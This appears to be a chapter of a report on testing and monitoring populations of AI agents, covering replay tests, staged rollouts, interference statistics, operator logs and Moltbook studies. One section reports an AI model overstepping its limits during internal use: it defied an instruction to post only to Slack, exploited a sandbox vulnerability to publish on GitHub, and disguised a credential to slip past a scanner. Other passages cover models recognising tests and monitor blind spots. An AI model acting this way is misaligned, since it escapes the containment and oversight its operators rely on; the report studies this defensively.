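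Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a group test's prediction with the behaviour of the same kind of population after release. For single models, the forecasts did fairly well. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays by Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. When researchers at OpenAI used public conversations instead of private logs, 95% of their forecasts fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is a wide margin, but the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000.

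OpenAI has since applied replay to agents. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had the model redo the last turn of each, and used another language model to imitate the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model acting as judge mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

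Astra's chain of thought still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mixture of models. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed such signs barely changed the comparison, with 57% fewer flags. That is reassuring, although a model could recognise a test without showing it in its chain of thought.

Replay is harder with groups of agents because it keeps the rest of the conversation fixed. Suppose a buying agent offered 90 and the selling agent replied with 95. If a new buying model offers 80 instead, the recorded reply no longer fits, because it was a response to 90. The tester has to run the selling agent as well, and that agent may belong to another company.

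An organisation that owns every agent can get around this by restoring a recorded starting point and running the whole group from there with the new model in place. A marketplace operator has records of both sides but doesn't have the agents. It could fit simple models to those records, such as a model of how much each seller raises its price after a surge in orders, and use these models in place of the real agents in a test. They would be more realistic than invented sellers, but only while the real sellers kept the same pricing rules.

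## Staged rollout: releasing to part of the population first

In a staged rollout, other companies' real agents take part, so nobody has to imitate them. The drawback is that some real users are the first to experience any failure.

### How a staged rollout works

A typical rollout starts with the developer's staff, moves to trusted outside testers and then to a small share of users, and ends with general release. Before each step, the developer should choose a metric to watch, a threshold for stopping the rollout, a waiting period before the next step, and a way to restore the old system.

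Suppose a shopping agent will handle a million tasks a day once everyone has it. Its developer first releases it to 1% of users, counts unauthorised purchases, and plans to stop if it finds more than 5 in 100,000 tasks. It keeps the old version running so that it can move users back within minutes. Over two weeks, the agent completes 140,000 tasks. If none of them includes an unauthorised purchase, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at about 2 in 100,000 tasks, compared with 300 in 100,000 after a clean test of 1,000 runs. The tasks also come from real users, so the developer doesn't have to guess what people will ask for.

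The same two weeks provide much less evidence about group behaviour, because all 140,000 tasks together make only one observation of something like a price spiral. The metric also has to cover the whole market, because complaints from the developer's own users won't show whether the new agents are pushing up prices for everybody. Some effects also appear slowly, which is one reason health agencies keep monitoring vaccines after the trials end.

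### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

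Those stages differed in the size of the model, not the number of users, since anyone could download each version. The waits gave researchers time to study misuse, but OpenAI could only delay the next version, not take back one it had released. It didn't fully control the delay either, because in August two researchers from Brown University published their own replica of the full model.

OpenAI runs its current models on its own servers, so it can withdraw access. GPT-6 Astra is the first model it rates as Critical for cybersecurity, meaning the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to open the most advanced cyber capabilities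 first to a small group of testers and then to customers of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

The rest of the model reached the public quickly. The first users, on 3 September, were a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). One day later, OpenAI was extending it to Business customers and Pro subscribers, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Cheaper Plus accounts began to get access within days, while free users got none. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "messy" rollout, and Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* adds that the company offered usage resets to subscribers who were still waiting. A developer that sets a waiting period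 should expect pressure from paying customers to shorten it.

These stages suited their main purpose of keeping dangerous cyber capabilities away from attackers, but they are weak evidence about group behaviour. A day is too short for most interactions to develop. OpenAI also selected the first customers through a security programme, so they probably don't resemble later users. *Path to Astra* gives no threshold for halting the expansion and no minimum wait between stages, although OpenAI may have set both privately.

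OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that covers all external use of Astra involving tools and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. But it checks one agent at a time, so it would miss a price spiral.

Governments can influence how developers stage a release. In June, OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). By November, OpenAI had a more formal procedure of its own, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), with three stages (research in closed environments, internal use, external release) and a required safety review before a model advances.

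### A failure found during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a useful example of an early release stage revealing a problem that none of the company's tests had caught. It describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI staff used under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

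In one case OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the contest's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its entry publicly. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran.

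OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each action alone. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

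The case is good evidence that a small, closely monitored stage can find failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI assessed its own result, gave no counts, and acknowledged that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour.

The model's output also spread beyond the staff who had access to it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company, Prime Intellect, was running in the same contest. Opus had read the post and used its idea, a harmless improvement in training. A bad instruction could have spread the same way, from a model that only OpenAI's staff could use to an agent that OpenAI had nothing to do with.

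### Why an ordinary comparison misleads

Statisticians say there is interference when the treatment of one unit (here, giving an agent a new version) changes the outcome of another. Interference causes problems for the A/B comparison, the usual way of judging a partial release, in which the developer gives the new version to a random group, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the two groups' averages. The comparison is sound only if the group on the old version shows what would have happened without the release.

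Suppose 1,000 shoppers compete each day for 100 discounts of $10. With the old agents, everyone has the same chance, so the average saving is $1. The developer then gives 100 shoppers a new agent that gets to the discounts first. Those shoppers save $10 each and the other 900 save nothing, so comparing the two groups shows a gain of $10 per shopper. At full release, 1,000 equally fast agents compete for the same 100 discounts, so the average saving is $1 again and the real gain is zero.

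A comparison can also hide harm. Suppose the new agents place their orders in bursts, and sellers respond by raising everyone's prices 50 cents for each 10% of shoppers who have the new agent. At 10%, both groups pay 50 cents more, so the comparison shows no difference. The developer goes ahead, and at full release every shopper pays $5 more.

Running old and new versions together can itself cause failures, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in 2012 after updating only some of its servers.

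One common way to reduce spillover is to give the new version to whole clusters of units that interact mainly with one another. This requires knowing which units affect which others, and many networks don't divide cleanly into clusters.

### Forecasting full release from the early stages

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) uses the rollout stages in place of a map of the network. In its example, LinkedIn might release a feature to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of users over five days. The method measures the average outcome across the whole population at each stage, including people without the feature, and extends the trend to 100%.

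Let F(p) be that average when a randomly chosen share p has the new version. The developer wants to know F(1) − F(0), the difference between releasing to everyone and releasing to no one.

The main assumption limits how complicated the interactions can be. Suppose an agent's outcome depends on each of its contacts separately and on pairs of contacts, but not on larger combinations. When the developer chooses at random, any one contact has the new version with probability p, and both members of a pair have it with probability p² in a large population. Adding up these effects over all agents gives

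F(p) = a + bp + cp²

The values of a, b and c depend on the network, but the developer can estimate them from three measurements without knowing the network. If combinations of up to β contacts matter, F is a polynomial of degree β, and the developer needs β + 1 measurements, including one from before the release.

Suppose the average price paid is $100 before release, $100.70 at 10% release and $101.80 at 20%. The quadratic through these three points is F(x) = 100 + 5x + 20x², where x is the fraction of the population included in the release. It predicts a price of $125 at full release, an increase of $25. A straight line through the first and last points would predict an increase of $9. An A/B comparison could have shown no difference if both groups were paying the same prices.

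This forecast is weak because it extrapolates far beyond the data. The formula is F(1) = 36F(0) − 80F(0.1) + 45F(0.2), so any error in measuring F(0.1) is multiplied by 80. If noise makes that measurement 10 cents too high, the forecast drops from $125 to $117. Cortez and colleagues show that with evenly spaced stages up to a share p, the variance grows with (β/p)^(2β), so the typical error grows with (β/p)^β. For a rollout that stops at 20%, that factor is 5 when β is 1, 100 when β is 2 and 3,375 when β is 3. Larger populations reduce the error, but a developer that sets β too low in order to reduce noise will miss the more complicated interactions.

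In simulations on invented networks, the method gave the right answer on average, while A/B comparisons and standard regressions stayed wrong however large the population was. The networks in those simulations didn't change, and nothing else disturbed the outcomes. But in an agent marketplace, sellers change their prices for other reasons during the five days, and if everyone reads the same price, every agent is a contact of every other. The bound on the error loosens as the number of contacts grows, so it guarantees little in such a market.

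*Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) describes a way to reduce this noise. The developer first selects part of the population and then runs the stages only inside it. A developer willing to expose 15% of users could select 40% of them and release to 37.5% of that group. The total is the same, but the measurements come from shares of the group that are closer to 100%. With β at 3, the error factor in the extrapolation falls from 8,000 to about 500. However, the method misses effects that depend on contacts both inside and outside the selected group, so when all effects go in the same direction, the estimate is too small. Selecting whole clusters reduces this loss, but if the clusters differ a lot, the result depends on which ones the developer picks.

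Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues also cite two other uses for a rollout. Han and colleagues (2022) built statistical tests that detect whether interference is present, and Boyarsky and colleagues (2023) used a rollout to choose among models of interference. For a developer that has only run A/B comparisons, a test for interference is probably the better place to start, since it requires no forecast.

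### A threshold that the early stages can't show directly

Cortez and colleagues note that the polynomial method's assumption generally excludes threshold effects, where little changes until enough of an agent's contacts have the new version. This limitation matters a great deal for groups of agents, because behaviour that spreads from agent to agent also has a threshold in the population as a whole.

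The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose agents with a new version can pick up a bad instruction from one another and pass it on, while other agents ignore it, and the reproduction number at full release is 3. If agents meet at random and only a share p has the new version, only that share of the three can pick it up, and the reproduction number falls to

R = 3p

Each chain starts with one affected agent, which affects R others on average, which affect R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the chain dies out, and its average length is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

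| Share of agents with the new version | Reproduction number | Average chain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 agents |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.5 agents |
| 30% | 0.9 | 10 agents |
| 40% | 1.2 | no limit except the size of the population |

The instruction can spread widely only once more than one third of the population has the release, so expanding from 10% to 30% without trouble doesn't show that 40% is safe. If there are 100,000 agents, they pass the instruction on at random, and each can pick it up only once, a chain at 30% reaches 10 agents on average. At 40%, nearly a third of new chains take off, and each of those reaches about 12,500 agents.

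With the polynomial method, the developer would have far underestimated how long chains would become at full release. Its three-point formula, fitted to average chain lengths of 1 before release, 1.4 at 10% of the population and 2.5 at 20%, predicts chains of about 34 agents at full release, while the same model of spread gives about 94,000.

A developer who knows that a problem spreads between agents can use the length of its chains to forecast when it will take off. If the average chain involves M agents, then R, the average number of agents to which each affected agent passes the problem, is 1 − 1/M. At 10% adoption, M = 1.43 gives R = 0.3, and since R grows in proportion to adoption, it will reach 1 at 33%. The developer can make this forecast while a typical chain involves only one or two agents.

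The developer needs many chains to estimate the threshold. If the number of agents that each agent passes the instruction to varies as random counts usually do, 100 chains would put the threshold between about 26% and 51%, and 1,000 chains would put it between about 31% and 37%. Both ranges would be wider if a few well-connected agents did most of the spreading. The developer also has to wait for the chains to finish, because a chain cut off after a day looks shorter than it is.

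### Clusters, adaptation and other companies' agents

The forecast assumes that agents meet at random, but adoption usually comes in clusters. Suppose whole companies switch to the new version together and half of each agent's exchanges are with colleagues' agents. When overall adoption is only 10%, 55% of such an agent's contacts have the new version, so R is 1.65. A forecast based on scattered early testers would have put the danger point at 33% adoption. A developer can use clustering by making one stage a complete release inside a single company or marketplace. The local share is then close to 100%, and most of any damage stays within a group that has agreed to take part.

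People and agents also adapt as a release grows. Users may connect their agents to more services once more services have agents to talk to. If the number of contacts per agent doubles between 10% and 30% adoption, R at 30% is 1.8 instead of 0.9. Attackers may not bother to write a malicious instruction until enough agents could follow it, so the early stages may contain no chains to measure.

Other companies' agents are the hardest problem, because a developer can only stage its own. Suppose three developers each release a new version to 15% of the population, and the agents of all three pass on the same bad instruction. Together they make up 45%, so R is 1.35 and the instruction can spread widely. But each developer sees only the links between its own agents. In its records, R appears to be 0.45 and the average chain is 1.8 agents, which implies a threshold of 33%, well above its own 15%.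 When the instruction comes back from a competitor's agent, it looks like the start of a new chain. The only sign of trouble in any one company's data is that new chains appear more and more often. To catch the problem, the developers would have to pool their records or agree on a combined limit.

Nobody can set such a limit for a model with open weights, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer can still test it in stages with staff and trusted partners, but publishing the weights makes the model available to everyone at once. After that, the developer can't measure the share of agents that use the model, hold that share below a third or move users back to an older version. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the people running the old one decide whether to install it.

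## Operators' records: what developers and platforms can measure

Once every user has the new version, the developer can no longer compare them with users on the old one. Most of what the developer learns after that comes from its own records. These can cover every task, which no test can, but each record describes one step by one agent, so the developer has to link the records to learn how groups behave.

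### From single steps to an interaction graph

Many tools for recording agents build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard developed for ordinary software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start time, end time, status and some context. As *A²E* (2026) explains, all the spans in one run share a trace identifier, and each is linked to its parent, the step that led to it. For instance, the parent of a tool call may be the model call that requested it.

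In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), the spans cover model calls, tool calls, memory, automatic safety checks and delegation from one agent to another. A typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans. Some developers get much of this data without extra work. OpenAI's kit for building agents records model outputs, tool calls, handoffs and safety checks by default, according to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026).

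A trace can easily break at a handoff, because the sending agent's software has to attach the trace identifier to its message and the receiving agent's software has to read it and continue the trace. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this, and the platform in *Traccia* (2026) puts the identifiers in standard web headers so that the trace continues when agents run on different services. Without a shared identifier, the operator has to match up separate logs afterwards. The operator of the five-agent system in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) has to do this because each agent writes its own log.

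With joined traces, the operator can draw an interaction graph. *MAADBench* (2026) links agent A to agent B if B acts straight after A. This takes little computation, but B can follow A without being influenced by it. If the software always runs the agents in the same sequence, the links may show only the schedule.

A graph that includes only agents can also miss real influence. In the AI Village, Claude Sonnet's empty file misled agents that came across it in a shared folder, so a graph of messages wouldn't link Sonnet to them. The graphs in *EAIR* (2026) include documents and tools as nodes, so they would show the file connecting Sonnet to the agents that read it.

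It's less clear how much a graph helps someone who already has the full record of a run. In an *EAIR* experiment, an auditing agent examined 100 recorded runs with planted risks. It recovered the planted risks whether it had a fully labelled graph, an unlabelled graph or no graph. Graphs are probably more useful for populations, where nobody can read every record.

Even a complete trace may not show on whose behalf an agent acted. If a purchasing agent receives one request from a sales agent and another from a finance agent, then makes a single payment, the log may look the same whichever request the payment served. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that standard logs can fail in this way, and proposes attaching a record of each delegation to the trace.

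### Five measures of a population

Reading a few traces by hand can suggest a pattern but can't confirm it at scale, which was the reason for building the trace-searching system in *Insights Generator* (2026). An operator that wants to describe a whole population needs numbers. Five useful ones are:

| Measure | Definition | Group failures it would reveal | Group failures it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
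| Concentration of links | The sum of the squared shares of exchanges that go to each agent, seller or tool | Dependence on one agent or tool that could mislead everyone | Errors that spread evenly through the population |
| Correlated actions | How much more the number of agents acting at once varies than it would if they acted independently | Price surges, runs on a shared resource, matching price rises | Errors that pass slowly from agent to agent |
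| Similarity of messages | The share of messages that nearly match an earlier message from another agent | Copied instructions and repeated false claims | Reworded instructions, and coordination without messages |
| Length of error chains | The average number of agents that an error reaches from one starting point | Errors and bad instructions that spread | Harm in which no agent makes an error |
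| Change from a baseline | The gap between a measure's current value and its usual range | Sudden changes, including ones nobody predicted | Slow drift, and harm that was present from the start |

The result can depend heavily on the period the operator measures. In the price example, all 10,000 buyers use one seller in each round, so the concentration of orders is 1, the maximum. Over three rounds, each seller gets a third of the orders and concentration falls to 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, the same as in a calm market with three equal sellers. An operator that checked only daily totals would see nothing unusual.

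Correlated actions are easy to see in a large population and nearly invisible in a small one. Suppose each of n agents has a probability p of switching seller in a given minute, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The variance of the number that switch is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 10,000 independent agents and p at 1%, about 100 switch each minute, with a standard deviation of about 10. If the correlation ρ is only 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large and the standard deviation rises to about 100, which a marketplace operator would easily notice. For a company with 10 agents in the same market, the same correlation raises the standard deviation by only about 4%, which the company would almost certainly not notice.

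A high correlation between agents' actions doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Agents that all buy umbrellas when it rains, for example, are responding sensibly to the same weather. Similar messages are ambiguous too, because agents that run on the same model may phrase things alike without having interacted.

Gaps in the records distort measures of error chains more than other measures. If the records miss one handoff in three, a reproduction number of 0.9 appears to be 0.6, and the average chain appears to be 2.5 agents long instead of 10. The operator also has to know which messages contain errors, and usually a person or another model has to judge that.

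Operators can detect a problem by comparing data with a baseline, even without a theory of its cause. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms weren't language models and had no way to communicate with one another, so reading messages would not have revealed the problem. The researchers could see the change because they had data on margins from before the sellers adopted the algorithms. A marketplace that opens with pricing agents already in place has no such baseline.

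### What operators have published

The most detailed public account of agents in use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of other companies use to build on its models. It also draws on sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, including a sample of 500,000 sessions for some analyses.

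The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A test before release would not have shown how people's supervision changes with experience.

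In the API sample, nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible.

These figures are estimates. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share with human involvement is probably lower. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some actions were real. For instance, it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Even so, the study provides a denominator, which a list of incidents lacks. Ten mistaken emails are a much higher error rate if agents sent a hundred emails than if they sent a million.

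Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic checked some of its classifier's labels against telemetry, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes.

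Neither study covers exchanges between different owners' agents. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into one session, so it analysed each tool call in isolation. If a customer's agent messaged another company's agent, the data could include the message as a tool call but wouldn't connect it to the other agent's reply. The Claude Code sessions are complete, but they come from one product, and Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it calls a substantial share of activity. Agents running without a person present are probably the most likely to deal with other agents, so this omission matters. No other operator appears to have published a study of exchanges between different owners' agents.

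### How Anthropic studies conversations without reading them

Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis began with *Clio* (2024), which describes a system for finding patterns in millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from the summaries such a system produces, describes the system's steps. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards those with few conversations or users. Another model then scores each cluster's summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

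Anthropic first used the method to learn what people do with its chatbot. In 2026 it used its privacy-preserving tools to study agents, including how long they work and what risks they take.

The method suits common behaviour much better than rare failures. *CLIOPATRA* uses 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. If one tool call in 100,000 were part of a harmful pattern, a sample of a million calls would contain about ten of them, and a minimum of 50 would remove them all. Anthropic acknowledges that its study won't show tasks that only a few customers perform.

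Grouping records into clusters of anonymous descriptions makes it harder to build an interaction graph, because the graph needs an identifier that stays with each agent from one exchange to the next, and the clusters deliberately omit it. An operator could keep both kinds of record under different access rules, but it would then hold the sensitive data that the clusters were meant to protect.

### What practitioners told NIST

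*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report published in March, is the broadest survey of these difficulties. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, attended by staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a literature review that grew from 23 papers to 87.

They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring:

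- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operations (whether its infrastructure gives consistent service)
- human factors (whether it is transparent to people and of high quality)
- security (whether attackers can exploit or misuse it)
- compliance (whether it follows laws and standards)
- large-scale impacts (whether it promotes human flourishing)

Participants described a lack of trusted standards, qualified staff, and good labelled data for checking outputs. They said competition encourages companies to move fast and gives them little reason to report incidents. Some said it was often unclear what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly. Employers also can't count the agents and chatbots their staff use through personal accounts, so even the totals a company uses to calculate rates may be wrong.

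Fragmented logging is the barrier that affects groups of agents most directly. Logs from different machines are hard to join, and Rao and colleagues cite research pointing out that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. They also ask how an incident system could capture harm spread so thinly across thousands of people that no individual would notice it. The price spiral causes this kind of harm, because each buyer pays only a few dollars too much.

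The survey is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult in early 2025, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues also limited it to an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, which is narrower than an agent ecosystem. An organisation could do well in all six categories and still know nothing about a pattern that its agents and other organisations' agents create together.

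### The population-scale monitoring gap

A company that has records only of its own agents' exchanges faces the population-scale monitoring gap. If it owns 10% of the agents in a market and agents meet at random, its agents take part in 19% of exchanges. It has records from both sides in only 1% of all exchanges, and no record of the 81% that don't involve its agents.

Reid and colleagues list two remedies for settings with shared rules. The agreement between participants can require them to report incidents to one another, so that they don't each have to discover the same failure. The shared infrastructure can combine data from all participants into measures of the whole population. For pricing agents, they suggest looking for synchronised price moves and mutually reinforcing bids.

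Pooled totals would be enough for some measures. If every company reported how many of its agents switched seller each minute, the platform could add up the numbers and find a correlation that no company could see alone. Totals would not be enough to measure the length of error chains, because the platform would need to know which agent in one company affected which agent in another. That requires linked records and agent identifiers that work across companies.

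A platform that sits between agents is better placed to monitor them, but its tools may be poor. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, audited Agentverse, a platform with more than 36,000 registered agents. Developers could get an agent's recent logs only by repeatedly requesting them, and they couldn't search the logs on the platform. Agentverse kept logs only for a rolling window, so a developer who hadn't saved them elsewhere couldn't compare this month's activity with last year's.

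On the open internet, partial substitutes such as voluntary pooling and statistical detection are still at an early stage, and Reid and colleagues add that nobody has settled what kind of institution would run them. They also discuss a proposal to search interaction graphs for groups of agents that have together gained dangerous capabilities, but the infrastructure to do this on the open internet doesn't exist.

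### Ten real alarms among 10,000 false ones

Even an operator with complete records has to find the few harmful exchanges in them. Suppose agents on a platform have a million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. The operator's detector flags 99% of harmful exchanges (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

If 10 of a day's 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a detector that is right 99% of the time catches an average of 9.9 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

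Better sensitivity would hardly help, since even perfect sensitivity would add only one real alarm every ten days. The false-positive rate matters far more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001% for half of the alarms to be real.

Operators could check the flagged exchanges again with a second detector. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and 9.8 real cases would remain, so about one alarm in 11 would be real. But two language models may well misread the same messages. If the second wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alarms, 3,000 would remain.

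The operator could also use the interaction graph. Suppose it divides the million exchanges into about 333,000 linked chains of three and responds only when the detector flags all three exchanges in a chain. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a harmless chain is one in a million, or about one false alarm every three days across all the chains. The detector would still catch 97% of chains in which all three exchanges are harmful. In practice, linked messages are usually about the same subject, so a harmless discussion of computer viruses might set off the detector three times in a row. The method also misses harm confined to one exchange, so an operator would use it alongside other checks.

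### Storage, privacy and people

Recording everything takes a lot of storage. Suppose the agents on a platform complete a million tasks a day and each task produces 64 spans, the number in one example run in *When Agentic Executions Fail*. At 10 kilobytes a span, the operator would store 640 gigabytes a day, or about 230 terabytes a year.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend logging less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily. They point to network security, where operators may log only one in every 1,000 packets. Sampling works for common behaviour, but at that rate it would capture a real case of the harmful exchanges above only about once every 100 days. It would also break most chains, because the operator would rarely keep two consecutive steps.

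Choosing which agents to monitor by the stakes of their individual tasks has a similar weakness. Agents that buy household goods would get little monitoring, even though 10,000 of them can together cause a price spiral.

Operators would probably do better to keep a thin record of every exchange, with the sender, receiver, time and type of action, and to keep the full text only for risky or suspicious cases. At 200 bytes a span, the thin record takes about 13 gigabytes a day and is enough to measure concentration and correlated actions. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* can also store a short code computed from each tool call's input. Identical inputs give identical codes, so an operator could count exact copies without keeping the text. This wouldn't find near matches, because changing one word changes the code.

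Even limited records may not be anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user. They also cite legal obstacles to sharing fuller logs, which may contain personal data that a company can't pass on without consent. Promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

The computation needed for monitoring is falling. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one set of real-time safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flags.

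Reviewers' time is harder to save. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each of the 10,000 alarms, the operator needs more than 100 people working eight-hour days. Many cases also require specialist knowledge. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents vet new clients, where a reviewer must decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. They report that 71% of staff in security operations centres, who do similar work, experience burnout.

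Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer, slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds it, and planting known bad cases in the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted cases, the operator could expect them to act on about seven of the ten real alarms.

Group failures need a different kind of review, because every purchase in the price spiral looks correct on its own. The reviewer needs to see orders and prices for the whole market over time and have the authority to delay or pause trading. In a shared marketplace, that authority usually belongs to the company that runs it.

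## Outside observation: studies of agents on public platforms

People who don't run a platform can still study the agents on it if the agents' activity is public. They see less than an operator does, because they can read what an agent posts but not the instructions its owner gave it or what it did elsewhere afterwards. But outside researchers can study agents from many owners at once, which no single owner can do, and other researchers can check their work. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the main example.

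### How agents take part in Moltbook

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities, comment on them, and vote them up or down. People can read the site, but its rules allow only agents to post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an owner installs a file of instructions telling the agent to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it step by step. The steps include checking the feed and possibly commenting or writing a post.

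Moltbook's staff can change what thousands of agents do by editing one file that the agents follow. This complicates any claim about group behaviour, because agents that act alike may be following the same file without influencing one another.

### The Moltbook Observatory Archive

*The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) is the best-documented public record of Moltbook. Its software requests the 50 newest posts from the platform's public interface every two minutes, refreshes agents' profiles every 15 minutes, and never posts or votes. In 78 days, from 27 January to 14 April 2026, it collected 2,615,098 posts by 175,886 agents, and 1,213,007 comments.

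Gautam and colleagues collected at most fifty posts every two minutes, or 36,000 a day. That was enough for a typical day in March or April, when the median was 20,421 posts. It was far too few for 9 February, when agents published 371,085 posts and the researchers estimate they caught fewer than 10%. The comments have larger gaps. Gautam and colleagues' archive holds at least one comment for only 23.8% of the 728,759 posts that Moltbook listed as having comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a different collector and retrieved 6.7 million comments in the first 40 days, more than five times as many as the archive holds for 78 days. An interaction graph built from the archive would probably miss most of the links between agents.

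The archive also gives a better denominator than the platform's own figures for estimating how common a behavior is among agents. Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents, but the number that posted during the archive's 78 days was only about 12% of that. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the platform until 6 October and found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented. The number active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. If 100 agents a week were spreading malicious instructions, they would be 0.007% of registered accounts but at least 0.8% of the agents active in a recent week.

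Counting the people behind the agents is harder. Security researchers identified only about 17,000 owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But 98.8% of those accounts had the default picture, and the median account had no followers. One person can open many such accounts, so a one-to-one link between accounts and agents doesn't show that each agent has a different owner.

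### Do the agents influence one another?

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February. They concluded that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted post. They took a share above one half as a sign that upvotes made the agent post more. The share was highest among the most popular agents.

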